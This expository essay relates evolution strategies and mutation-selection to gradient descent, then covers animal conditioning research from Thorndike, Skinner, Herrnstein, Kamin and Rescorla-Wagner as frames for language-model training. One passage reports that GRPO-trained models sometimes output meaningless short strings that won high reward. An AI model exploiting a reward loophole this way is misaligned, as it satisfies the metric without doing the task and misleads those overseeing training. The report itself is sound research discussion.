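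Evolution strategies can also find which way to change the weights where the score has no slope. Suppose a network with one weight scores 1 if the weight is above 1 and 0 otherwise. At a weight of 0, a small change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. But if the mutations have a standard deviation of 1, about 15.9 per cent of the mutated copies score 1. If the original weight were 0.1, about 18.4 per cent of them would. The average score of the copies therefore rises with the weight, so an evolution strategy can learn to increase it. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, describe this as smoothing the fitness landscape, which is why these methods can train networks that backpropagation cannot.

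### The number of trials

The four mutations gave the exact answer because they covered both weights evenly. With only (0.3, 0.3) and its mirror image (−0.3, −0.3), the estimate would have been (4, 4), which moves w2 the wrong way, because a mirrored pair measures the slope along only one line. The other pair gives (8, −8), and averaging the two estimates gives (6, −2).

Real evolution strategies draw their mutations at random, so the errors cancel only gradually. Kaya and Hashemi give the error for mirrored pairs of normally distributed mutations when the loss is nearly straight over the distance the mutations cover. With *d* weights and *N* pairs, the average squared error is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the gradient. For two weights, 300 pairs bring the typical error down to a tenth of the gradient's length. A single weight matrix in a language model may have 4,096 rows and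 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The same accuracy would take about 1.7 billion pairs. Backpropagation computes all 16.8 million slopes for a batch of data in one backward pass.

Evolution strategies may still work for language models despite this error, because the number of trials needed depends on how many directions affect the loss, which may be far smaller than the number of weights. Suppose the two-weight network had another 998 weights that made no difference to the loss. Mutating them would not change any score, so the estimates for w1 and w2 would be as good as before. The other weights would drift at random and do no harm.

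In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar explanation for why only 30 mutated copies per step were enough to fine-tune models with billions of weights. They note that other researchers have found fine-tuning to depend on relatively few directions. Pretraining seems different, since Sarkar and colleagues found that it needs large populations. They consider methods that try just one mutation and its mirror image unsuitable for it. A network that starts from random weights still has almost everything to learn, so many more directions probably matter.

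### Random mutations that follow the gradient on average

Whitelam and colleagues analyse a simpler procedure, which mutates one network and then keeps or discards the mutation. Each mutation adds an independent, normally distributed random number with variance σ² to every weight. The procedure keeps the mutation if the loss does not rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ) if the loss rises by Δ, so a larger β makes rejection more likely. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule.

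For small mutations, a short calculation gives the average movement. Take one weight and suppose that the loss has slope *g* there.

- If the procedure accepted every mutation, increases and decreases would cancel, and the weight would not move on average.
- The procedure rejects only mutations that raise the loss. A change of ε in the uphill direction raises it by about *g*ε, and the probability of rejection is then about β*g*ε.
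- Each rejection prevents a movement of ε, so the average movement prevented is β*g* times the average of ε², counting only the uphill half of the mutations. That half contributes σ²/2.
- The average step is therefore −(βσ²/2)*g*, which is a gradient step with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

With many weights, the same result holds for each one, because the mutations are independent and their effects on one another cancel on average.

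If σ is 0.01 and β is 1 in the two-weight network at (0, 0), the learning rate is 0.00005 and the average step is (0.0003, −0.0001). The random part of each step has a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each weight, which is 33 times the average movement in w1. The downhill movement therefore takes roughly a thousand attempts to become as large as the accumulated random movement. The procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with a lot of noise. Over a very long run, it visits each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to e^(−βU), where U is the loss, so it can sample a Bayesian posterior as Langevin dynamics does.

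If β is infinite, the procedure accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss. The average step still points downhill, but its length is σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, no matter how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues compare this to clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of steps.

Neither version needs a population, since the derivation involves one network with no competitors. This matters for the Darwinian answer because the equivalence depends only on mutation and testing, not on copying, inheritance by offspring or competition between variants.

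Whitelam and colleagues checked the theory by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. Their first network had 30 hidden units and 90 parameters, and they accepted only mutations that did not raise the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a deeper network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging the weights from 100 runs produced essentially the same network as gradient descent. When they made the mutations 1,000 times larger, the results no longer matched gradient descent.

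They tested the finite-β rule on a network with 256 hidden units, with β set to 1,000. Individual runs looked very little like gradient descent, though the average of 1,000 runs still approximated it. A developer who trains a network once gets an individual run, not the average. They found that with larger mutations, networks could keep learning without following the path of gradient descent, until the mutations became so large that learning stopped.

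### A proof for natural selection

A proof posted on an online forum extends the argument to a simple model of reproduction. A parent divides into two offspring, each with small random mutations. One of them survives to become the next parent, and the fitter one is more likely to survive. On average, the surviving line moves up the gradient of fitness.

The proof assumes a constant fitness function, a genome made of a fixed number of continuous quantities, and mutations that are equally likely in every direction and whose size approaches zero. It also assumes a population of one or two and no exchange of genes. A second version, given only in outline, allows a large population whose members exchange genes freely, so that each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or disappears, but it does not allow new species to form. The proof's author accepts that none of these assumptions is wholly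 true of real organisms.

A critic on the forum objected that this does not amount to equivalence with SGD, because the noise has a different distribution and the step size depends differently on the gradient. The author replied that both were minor details, since momentum and Adam also change the step size and people still count them as gradient methods.

The reply is convincing about step size. Under Whitelam and colleagues' two rules, the strictness of selection determines whether the average step grows with the slope or has a fixed length, and practical optimisers differ at least as much in how they set step size. The reply is less convincing about noise. If a network fits every example perfectly, every batch gives a gradient of zero and SGD's noise disappears, but mutations would keep disturbing the weights. Batch noise may also disturb some regions more than others, which mutations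 of equal size in all directions would not reproduce.

The critic also argued that a real population would not stay together in a network's complicated loss landscape. Its members would start from almost the same place but spread into different valleys, and end up resembling many separate training runs. The first version of the proof avoids this by keeping only one survivor at a time, and the second by mixing the genes of the whole population.

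### Experiments up to 2018

Practical interest in evolution strategies revived in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues applied them to deep networks that controlled simulated bodies and played video games. According to Qiu and colleagues, they performed about as well as reinforcement learning but needed more trials. (Accounts of the scale differ. Qiu and colleagues give a population of 10,000, and Sarkar and colleagues a maximum of 1,440.)

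The same year, Zhang, Clune and Stanley compared the method with SGD on an image-processing network with around three million weights. Qiu and colleagues report that the method came close to SGD's performance when the population was large enough. The theory of the estimator predicts this, since more trials give a better estimate of the gradient.

Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained a network of nearly 167,000 weights with an evolution strategy and, separately, with finite differences, a method that estimates the gradient at a single point. The networks trained with the evolution strategy were more robust to random changes in their weights. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the evolution strategy raising the average score of all the mutated copies, whereas finite differences raise the score of one network.

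A one-weight example shows how these aims can conflict. Suppose the score is 10 for weights between 0 and 0.1, 6 for weights between 2 and 4, and 0 elsewhere. The best single network is in the narrow first range, but if mutations have a standard deviation of 0.5, mutated copies of a network at 0.05 average only about 0.8, because most of them land outside that range. Copies of a network at 3 average about 5.7. An evolution strategy would therefore favour the network at 3 over the one at 0.05, even though its own score is lower.

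### Evolution strategies on language models

Few researchers expected the method to work for language models. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, in which the difficulty of searching through weights grew with the square of their number. Qiu's team nevertheless mutated every weight in models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. In each step they tried 30 mutated copies, rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplied each mutation by its copy's score, and moved the model by the average of the results. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so differences in score came only from the mutations.

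Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, for example, a model can answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. PPO and GRPO are standard policy-gradient methods, which sample different answers from one model, while the evolution strategy tries different models. All the methods evaluated the same total number of training examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

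| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

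The evolution strategy did best on all seven models with one fixed group of settings, although Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning separately for each model. It also usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to match the reinforcement learning's final performance. One possible reason is that the smallest model almost never solved a puzzle before fine-tuning, so sampling its answers produced almost no successes to reinforce, whereas mutating its weights could produce a model that succeeded more often. But these results come from a single type of puzzle, and the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

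In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared the solutions that the methods found. They rewarded a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without rewarding correctness. They used KL divergence to measure how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities had moved from the original's. One evolution-strategy setting reached a mean reward of 0.919 with a divergence of 0.813, while the best GRPO setting reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.591. Rewards also varied less between runs under the evolution strategy, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008 in its two settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

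When GRPO had little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, the models it trained sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols that earned a high reward. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, but its models never did this in the reported runs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that when a model exploits a loophole, models with slightly different weights usually score badly, so a method that improves the average of many copies is less likely to settle there. The loophole corresponds to the narrow region in the one-weight example. They acknowledge having no direct evidence for this explanation, and four runs per setting on one simple reward cannot show that evolution strategies avoid loopholes in general.

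Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. Storing a separate random number for each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes a lot of memory, and each copy of the network needs its own set. EGGROLL can instead build each matrix of mutations by multiplying a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so it stores only 8,192 numbers per copy. This made training billion-weight models with large populations about a hundred times faster. Sarkar and colleagues describe the method as competitive with GRPO at fine-tuning language models on reasoning tasks. On Countdown, a single processor could run 1,024 attempts at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO.

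They also pretrained a small language model from random weights without backpropagation, using up to 1,048,576 mutated copies per step. Its weights were all 8-bit integers, which are difficult to train with gradients. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, while a conventional network trained with backpropagation reached 3.58. The two networks had different designs, so the result does not show that mutation would train either one better. It does show that a network can learn next-token prediction without gradients. Whether pretraining is trial and error therefore depends on the procedure that changes the weights, not on the task or the text.

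Kaya and Hashemi have since made EGGROLL more efficient. The original tests each mutation and its mirror image. Their version tests each mutation once and compares its score with the average of the others. Given the same running time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments on models of up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gains were 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 percentage points for models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights. These gains are over another evolution strategy, so they don't show how the method would compare with reinforcement learning.

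Evolution strategies have been most competitive on tasks where the feedback is a score. On those tasks, policy-gradient methods also have to learn by sampling, so backpropagation gives them less of an advantage. In pretraining, the data contain the correct token at every position, and evolution strategies discard most of that information because they use only the total loss.

Evolution strategies are only partly Darwinian. They generate blind variation and test it, but at each step the computer moves the original network by an average of the copies' mutations and then discards all the copies. No copy leaves offspring of its own, so the copies fail Maynard Smith's test for a unit of evolution.

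### Selecting networks that learn quickly

Researchers trained one small architecture with a genetic algorithm and with gradient descent. Networks trained on facts about plants and animals learned broad categories before narrow ones under both methods, apparently because of the structure of the data. In another task, both methods produced networks that could balance a pole on a moving cart for the full 1,000 time steps, but the distributions of the forces they applied differed significantly between methods.

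The same researchers then combined the two processes by training every network in a generation briefly with gradient descent, scoring it afterwards, and breeding from those that scored best. The offspring inherited the weights their parents had before this training, plus mutations, so they did not directly inherit what their parents had learned. Selection therefore favoured networks that would learn well during this training over those that already performed well before it.

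Before any training, the evolved networks were no better than random ones at balancing the pole, and their loss on the plant and animal data stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations. But they learned much faster than networks with no evolutionary history, which needed an average of 1,597 passes through the plant and animal data to reach the required loss. After 4,000 generations, the average was 148. The evolved networks also learned in a different order, picking up broad and narrow categories together. Biologists call the influence of learning on the course of evolution the Baldwin effect.

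These were very small networks, trained on a laptop, so the size of the speed-up may mean little for language models. The experiment is still useful because it separates the two processes. Selection changes which starting weights exist in the next generation, and gradient descent changes each network's weights within a generation. Ordinary pretraining contains only the second process.

### What the limit leaves out

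The equivalence proofs show that blind mutation and testing can achieve, on average, the same result as a calculated gradient. Where the equivalence holds, the average path and the resulting network are the same, so results about how well gradient descent generalises should apply to this kind of evolution too. The proofs show that testing many small mutations is a slow way to measure the gradient, but they do not show that gradient descent tests mutations.

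The match also depends on the mutations being small. A mutation that changes every weight slightly can still move the network a long way, because its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. Sarkar and colleagues prove that an evolution strategy approaches the gradient if σ, the standard deviation of the mutations, shrinks faster than one divided by that square root as networks grow. For 7 billion weights, one divided by the square root is about 0.000012, and Qiu and colleagues used a σ of 0.001 in one of their conciseness settings. The theorem describes a trend as networks grow, so it cannot settle a single case. But if Qiu and colleagues' explanation of the results is right, the benefits come from averaging over a wide region, and that averaging vanishes in the limit where the strategy matches the gradient.

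Larger mutations can also make the outcome worse. Kaya and Hashemi construct an example in which EGGROLL's simplest mutations push a network away from the best solution, even though the gradient leads towards it.

A single large mutation can also cross a barrier. Suppose a network sits in a shallow valley at 0 and a much deeper one lies at 5, with high loss between them. Gradient descent with small steps stays at 0, since every slope nearby leads back there. A mutation of about 5 can land in the deeper valley, and selection will keep it because the loss is lower. In a network with billions of weights, though, very few large random mutations lower the loss.

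Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, makes another kind of jump. One parent in the two-weight example might have weights of (3, 1) and a loss of 4, and the other (0, −1) and a loss of 9. A child with the first parent's w1 and the second parent's w2 reaches (3, −1), where the loss is zero, in one step. Gradient descent from either parent would move straight toward the same point, but at a learning rate of 0.1 it would need many steps to get close. Recombination works here because each weight contributes to the loss separately. In the network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, the two weights interact. The settings (2.16, 2.77) and (−2.16, −2.77) both give the right output of about 6, but a child that takes *a* from the first and *b* from the second gives about −6. Neural networks have many such interactions, so mixing two good networks at random can easily produce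 a bad one.

A diverse population can also preserve several solutions. If two minima at −1 and 1 are equally good, natural selection can maintain variants at both, and the less common one may become useful when conditions change. When fitness depends on how common each type is, selection can keep this mixture stable indefinitely. An evolution strategy centred on 0 cannot preserve both solutions, because mutations of −1 and 1 with equal scores cancel out and the network stays at 0.

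## Animal conditioning experiments and reinforcement as selection

Animals also learn from the results of their actions, and psychologists have argued for over a century about whether this learning is a form of selection. If it is, the Skinnerian and Darwinian answers are versions of one answer, but otherwise training a model on rewards could be Skinnerian without being Darwinian.

### Thorndike's cats and Skinner's pigeons

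In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open from the inside. According to Dallas Baptist University's *Thorndike's Puzzle Box*, a cat usually struggled until it happened to move the latch, and over repeated trials it stopped doing what had not worked and moved the latch sooner. Escape times fell gradually and unevenly, which Thorndike took as a sign that the cats had not reasoned out how the latch worked.

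According to Thorndike's law of effect, in the 1911 wording that Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* reproduces, satisfaction soon after a response strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, so the response becomes more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. Under this law, the food that rewards a cat only strengthens the connection and is not part of what the cat learns. Later experiments on rats tested this feature of the law.

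Godfrey-Smith finds an earlier version of the idea in a book by Alexander Bain from 1859, the year of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, but Bain did not notice the resemblance to evolution. Skinner saw the resemblance and emphasized it heavily. His operant chamber was a box with an automatic feeder and a lever, or a disc for a pigeon to peck. The animal could respond as often as it liked without being put back in the box each time, so Skinner could measure how its rate of responding changed. Psychologists call a consequence that makes behaviour more frequent a reinforcer, and the process reinforcement.

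Skinner also developed shaping, which produces behaviour that an animal has never shown before. To teach a pigeon to turn in a full circle, a trainer first rewards any slight turn to the left. Once slight turns are common, the trainer rewards only the larger ones. The bird's range of movements shifts, and the trainer raises the standard again. Shaping is the best evidence that reinforcement resembles evolution, since each round of reward leads to variants that did not occur before. It is closer to selective breeding than to natural evolution, though, because the trainer knows from the start what the final behaviour should be.

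In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), Skinner argued that selection by consequences explains the evolution of species, the behaviour of individuals and the evolution of cultures, and that in all three it replaces explanations modelled on classical mechanics. He thought it occurred only in living things "or in machines made by living things". In the abstract of the reprinted paper, Skinner (1984) wrote that natural selection suits behaviour only to conditions like those of the past, so it favoured animals that could acquire new behaviour in new conditions. He added that a cultural practice survives because of its effect on the group, not because it reinforces individual members. Only the selection of individual behaviour is fast enough to observe from moment to moment, according to a passage quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation.

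### The matching law

In 1961, Richard Herrnstein reported a pattern that any theory of reinforcement has to explain. He gave three pigeons two keys to peck, with each key on a variable-interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable delay and the next peck collects it. The share of pecks on each key matched the share of rewards that came from it. If a pigeon gets 40 of its 60 rewards an hour from the left key, about two thirds of its pecks should be on the left. A pigeon that pecked only the better key would get less food, because a reward that becomes available on the other key waits there until the bird collects it.

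The law holds for many species, but only roughly. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports that most studies find undermatching, in which animals choose the better option less often than the law predicts. Researchers usually describe this by raising the ratio of rewards to a power below 1. With a power of 0.8, a reward ratio of 2 to 1 gives a peck ratio of about 1.74 to 1, so the pigeon would make about 1,900 of its 3,000 pecks on the left.

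### A law of effect based on covariance

Matthias Borgstede and colleagues have tried to turn Skinner's comparison into a theory by extending the Price equation to behaviour within one animal's life. They start from the question of why food is reinforcing at all. In Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, the answer is that a reinforcer is a statistical predictor of fitness, meaning that animals that get more of it tend to leave more descendants. The covariance-based law of effect then reads

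change in average behaviour = β × Cov(b, p) + δ

Here b is the amount of some behaviour in each of several similar episodes, p is the amount of the reinforcer in each, β is how much fitness rises per unit of the reinforcer, and δ is all the change that selection did not cause. Suppose a bird spends 4, 5 and 6 minutes at a feeding patch on three occasions and finds 8, 10 and 12 grains. The covariance of b and p is about 1.33. If β were 0.3, which is far too high for a real grain but keeps the arithmetic simple, selection would raise the bird's average time at the patch by 0.3 × 1.33, or about 0.4 minutes.

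Borgstede derives matching from this law. In a common formula for variable-interval schedules, a key delivers B/(1 + tB) rewards a minute, where B is the number of pecks a minute and t is the average wait in minutes. For example, the average wait might be one minute on the left key and two on the right, with the pigeon making 30 pecks a minute.

| Pecks a minute, left and right | Rewards an hour, left | Rewards an hour, right | Total |
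|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 56.3 | 29.0 | 85.3 |
| 20 and 10 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 85.7 |
| 25 and 5 | 57.7 | 27.3 | 85.0 |

The middle row brings in the most food and is the only one where pecks and rewards are split in the same ratio, 2 to 1. At that point small changes in behaviour no longer covary with the total, so selection stops. But the derivation relies on tiny differences. A pigeon that divides its pecks equally loses less than half a reward an hour, and it is hard to see how it would detect such a small difference through its own random variation.

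The derivation also works only where matching yields the most food. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* notes that animals often match even where this gets them fewer rewards. Defenders can respond by modelling each situation in more detail. Borgstede and Luque (2021), in *The Covariance Based Law of Effect*, do this for experiments in which a pigeon that has just switched keys must wait before its pecks can earn food. But defenders could also leave the discrepancy in δ, and then no result could count against the law. Borgstede and Anselme (2024), in *Model-Based Estimates for Operant Selection*, accept that the law is an identity and makes no testable predictions by itself. They compare it to Newton's second law, which also makes no predictions about a particular system until someone specifies the forces.

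Borgstede and Anselme's paper is the first to apply the theory to a behavioural experiment. Nine pigeons searched a board with 60 covered holes. Half of the holes contained a grain or pea, and coloured signs marked that half. Between the first and fourth days, the average number of items the birds found per unit of time doubled from 0.03 to 0.06, and their pecks became more accurate. The share of time they spent in the half with food fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.76, but Borgstede and Anselme estimate that selection raised this share by 0.38 on average.

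They get this figure by calculating the least time a bird with its day-four pecking would have needed in the right half to find food at its day-one rate. One pigeon had become so much faster and more accurate that about 20% of its time would have been enough. It actually spent 80% of its time there, and they attribute the difference to selection.

A weakness of the method is that its estimate is positive for any bird whose success rate rose, because it equals the day-four share of time multiplied by (1 − day-one success rate / day-four success rate). The same is true of Borgstede and Anselme's estimates for the speed and accuracy of pecking. All nine birds improved on all three measures, so all 27 estimates are positive and each of the three significance tests gives p = 0.004. Borgstede and Anselme do warn that the tests are not independent and that each estimate assumes selection acted on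 only one aspect of behaviour. Even so, the estimates show only that the birds got better at finding food, not that selection was responsible.

### A population of behaviours in a computer

In J. J. McDowell's much more definite theory, each simulated animal has a population of potential behaviours, which evolve. His laboratory at Emory University describes each behaviour as a string of ten binary digits that stands for a whole number from 0 to 1,023. One range of numbers might count as pecking the left key, and another as pecking the right.

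At each moment the simulated animal performs one behaviour from its population. If a reward follows, the program chooses parents for the next generation by their fitness, which in this theory means how close their numbers are to that of the rewarded behaviour. If no reward follows, the program chooses parents at random, according to Emory University's description. Each child gets a mixture of its parents' binary digits. For example, 500 (0111110100) and 506 (0111111010) could produce 510 (0111111110). Mutation then occasionally flips a digit. Flipping the first digit of 500 gives 1,012, which is a completely different behaviour.

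None of these rules refers to matching. McDowell and Caron (2007) ran simulated animals on schedules with a single source of reward and found that their response rates fitted the modern version of Herrnstein's hyperbola. In the equation's simple form, the response rate is kR/(R + r), where R is the rate of reward and k and r are constants. If k is 100 responses a minute and r is 20 rewards an hour, then 20, 80 and 180 rewards an hour should produce 50, 80 and 90 responses a minute. The simulated animals also match on schedules with two options. The laboratory reports that their behavior conforms to every valid equation of matching theory "exactly", without systematic error.

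This is a better result than the covariance law provides, because the simulation could have failed. It shows that a Darwinian process can produce matching, but other processes might too. In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, C. R. Gallistel asks whether animals find the right division of effort by trial and error or work it out from the reward rates they have learned. Trial and error should adjust slowly after the rates change, while an animal that has detected the change could adjust at once. In a 2001 experiment by Gallistel and colleagues, rats shifted their effort about as quickly as an ideal observer could have detected the change. That is hard to explain with any theory in which a population has to evolve toward the new balance, although a small population under strong selection might evolve quickly.

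### Whether anything is copied

McDowell's simulated behaviours pass Maynard Smith's test for a unit of evolution, since they multiply, resemble their parents and vary. Real lever presses are harder to fit to the test, because a press ends without producing offspring. François Tonneau and Michel Sokolowski raised this difficulty in a 2001 commentary, arguing that describing operant behaviour in terms of replication does not support a robust analogy with selection. If a pigeon pecks left 60 per cent of the time on Monday and 70 per cent on Tuesday, saying that one disposition in one bird has changed is simpler than saying that one type has increased in a population of pecks, and just as accurate.

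José Burgos reached a similar conclusion after spending about a decade on an extension of Skinner's theory that also covered Pavlovian conditioning. In *Selection by consequences, causality and essentialism* (Burgos, 2018), he recalls giving it up partly because a neural-network model that he and two colleagues had built within the theory turned out not to need the idea of selection. He also rejects Skinner's claim that selection replaces mechanical causes, because biologists can describe natural selection as a force acting on gene frequencies, and one theory of conditioning uses a behaviour's "momentum" to explain why it resists change. This second argument mainly damages Skinner's philosophy of causation. The network model matters more here, because a description that can be dropped from a model without affecting how it works probably doesn't describe the mechanism.

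In a 1948 experiment on "superstition", Skinner fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of them developed odd rituals, such as turning in circles. He concluded that food had accidentally strengthened whatever each bird was doing when the food arrived. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the procedure in 1971 and recorded the birds' behaviour in much more detail. Almost all of their pigeons ended up pecking as the next feeding approached. Some had been doing something else when food arrived in the early sessions, so accidental reinforcement could not explain why they switched to pecking. Regular feeding seems to trigger food-related behaviour by itself. Staddon and Simmelhag still compared learning with evolution, but they thought that psychology, like biology, needed a theory of where variants come from as well as a theory of selection.

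Selectionists have several replies. Palmer (2018) stresses that for a selectionist, variability is fundamental and there is no ideal type. A "lever press" is therefore a varied class of movements, much as a species is a varied class of animals. This is a fair answer to the question of which exact movement is selected, but it does not explain how one press gives rise to another. William Baum's *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm* (2026) treats species, organisms and activities all as processes extended in time, which makes the search for separate objects that copy themselves seem misguided. But selectionists who adopt this view can no longer point to anything like the dividing cells that settled the dispute over antibodies.

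Borgstede shares some of the critics' doubts. An earlier theory by Baum treated behaviours as the units of selection, with one set of trials as the parents and a later set as the offspring. In *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, Borgstede (2024) objects that this theory never fully explains how parent behaviours produce offspring behaviours. He instead makes the individual animal the unit and counts it as its own offspring as long as it survives. But he notes that fitness does not vary within an individual, so he has to replace it with a predictor of fitness, such as food. That predictor fails Gardner's criterion for selection, because a morning of successful foraging does not become a larger share of anything.

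Reinforcement is therefore trial and error, at least in cases like Thorndike's. But a process can be Skinnerian without being Darwinian in the strict sense, and the evidence that reinforcement involves a population of competing copies is weak.

### Blocking and the size of a surprise

Pavlovian conditioning seems further still from selection, because the animal does not have to try anything. Pavlov's dogs got their food after the bell whether or not they salivated. Leon Kamin showed in the late 1960s that conditioning requires more than two events occurring close together, contrary to what psychologists had long thought.

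Kamin trained rats to press a lever for food, then measured their fear of a signal by how much it slowed their pressing. One group heard a noise followed by a shock 16 times, then had 8 trials in which the noise and a light came on together, followed by a shock. A second group had only those 8 trials. Kamin then tested both groups with the light alone, on a scale where 0.5 means the rats pressed as usual and 0 means they stopped completely. The second group scored about 0.05. The first group scored about 0.45, so they were hardly afraid of the light, although they had experienced as many pairings of light and shock. Learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light. Kamin proposed that this happened because the shock no longer surprised the first group.

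Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation in 1972. Each signal has a strength V, and on each trial the strength of every signal present changes by

rate × (λ − total V of the signals present)

where λ is what actually happened, say 1 for a shock and 0 for none. The bracket is the prediction error. With one signal, a starting strength of 0 and a rate of 0.2, the first shock raises V by 0.2 × 1, to 0.2. The second raises it by 0.2 × 0.8, to 0.36, and the third by 0.2 × 0.64, to 0.488. Each step is smaller than the last because the shock is less surprising.

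The same rule is gradient descent. Take half the squared error as the loss:

½ × (λ − total V)²

The slope of the loss with respect to a signal's strength is −(λ − total V) if the signal is present and zero if it is absent. Multiplying each slope by the learning rate and subtracting the result from the signal's strength changes that strength exactly as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does. The animal corresponds to a single-layer network in which each signal has one weight and the output is the sum of the weights of the signals present.

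At the same rate, the rule gives the noise in Kamin's design a strength of about 0.972 after 16 trials. The light and the noise then share the remaining error of only 0.028, and after 8 trials together the light has a strength of about 0.014. In the second group, both signals start from 0, and the light reaches about 0.49. The rule reproduces the large difference between the groups without trying out any variants or rewarding any action.

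Selectionists also claim to explain blocking. De Haan and Simon (2024), in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, use it as their main example of how Borgstede's framework can do without the notion of a response's "strength", which they think explains nothing. They have a point, since a light that always accompanies the noise doesn't improve the prediction of danger. But Rescorla and Wagner's rule also specifies how the strengths change from trial to trial, and those changes follow a gradient.

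### Humean creatures and pretraining

Godfrey-Smith adds a floor to Dennett's tower for animals that learn by Pavlovian conditioning. He calls them "Humean creatures", after David Hume, who held that ideas which occur together come to prompt one another. An animal that could not tell good results from bad could still learn usefully in this way, as long as evolution had given it suitable responses to some of the events it learned to predict.

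An animal capable only of Pavlovian conditioning might learn that food arrives whenever the lever goes down, but that knowledge would not make it press the lever. It could only expect food once a press had happened. To press because pressing has brought food, it needs some way for the results of its actions to change what it does. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is harder to build, and the distribution of the two abilities among animals fits that view. Researchers have demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning in a worm with 302 neurons and perhaps in a sea anemone, but they have found learning from reward in far fewer groups. Some of the gaps may only reflect a lack of successful experiments.

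Pretraining is closer to Humean learning than to Skinnerian learning. The next token in the text is the same whatever the model predicted, just as Pavlov's dogs got food whether or not they salivated. The error is also calculated in the same way, apart from its sign. In the earlier example with four tokens, the slope for the correct token's score is the prediction minus what happened, or 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Rescorla and Wagner subtract the prediction from what happened.

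One limit of the comparison is that the line between the two kinds of conditioning is disputed. Godfrey-Smith reports the biologist Björn Brembs's view that most experiments involve both, since a rat that presses for food may also be learning that the feeling of pressing predicts food. Burgos calls a sharp separation untenable. Donahoe (2014) argues in *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event* that the same event is critical in both procedures. The procedures still differ in whether food depends on the animal's behaviour, as it did in Skinner's experiments but not in Pavlov's.

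A second limit is that pretraining resembles only the kind of Pavlovian learning that depends on surprise. The simple circuit that Godfrey-Smith describes, in which connections strengthen when neurons fire together, has no error term and would not produce blocking. Rescorla and Wagner's rule is also too simple to explain how some animals learn. In an experiment by Balleine, Espinet and González that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime. Some then drank unsweetened lime, and these rats later liked orange more than did rats whose lime had stayed sweet. They seem to have worked out that the orange had been the source of the sugar. The rule cannot explain this, because orange was absent when the rats drank the lime, and an absent signal has a slope of zero, so its strength cannot change. In a network with several layers, two signals can share weights, so training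 on one can change the response to the other, but not necessarily in the direction seen in the rats.

Finally, a language model's predictions can be used to write text, whereas a dog's expectation of food does not produce food. A pretrained model can therefore begin to act without having learned from the results of its actions. Humean learning explains how the model got its predictions but explains little about what it will do with them.

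### Rats and the food they work for

Thorndike's law of effect implies that a trained animal acts from a strengthened connection and need not have any idea of the reward to come. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then, with no lever available, they made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones, until each group refused the kind that had been followed by illness. Finally, they returned the lever but gave no pellets.

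If reward had only strengthened a connection between the box and pressing, the two groups should have pressed equally, because no press had ever led to illness. But the rats that had become averse to the pellets they had earned pressed less. Training with reward must have taught them that pressing brought that particular food, and they combined this representation of the outcome with the food's new value.

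This was not true of every rat. Adams reported in 1982 that rats which had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the same treatment, while those that had earned 500 kept pressing. Longer training with the same reward had apparently turned an action aimed at getting food into a habit. The difference shows only when the food loses its value, so the two groups could have looked alike before then.

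## From the law of effect to policy-gradient training of language models

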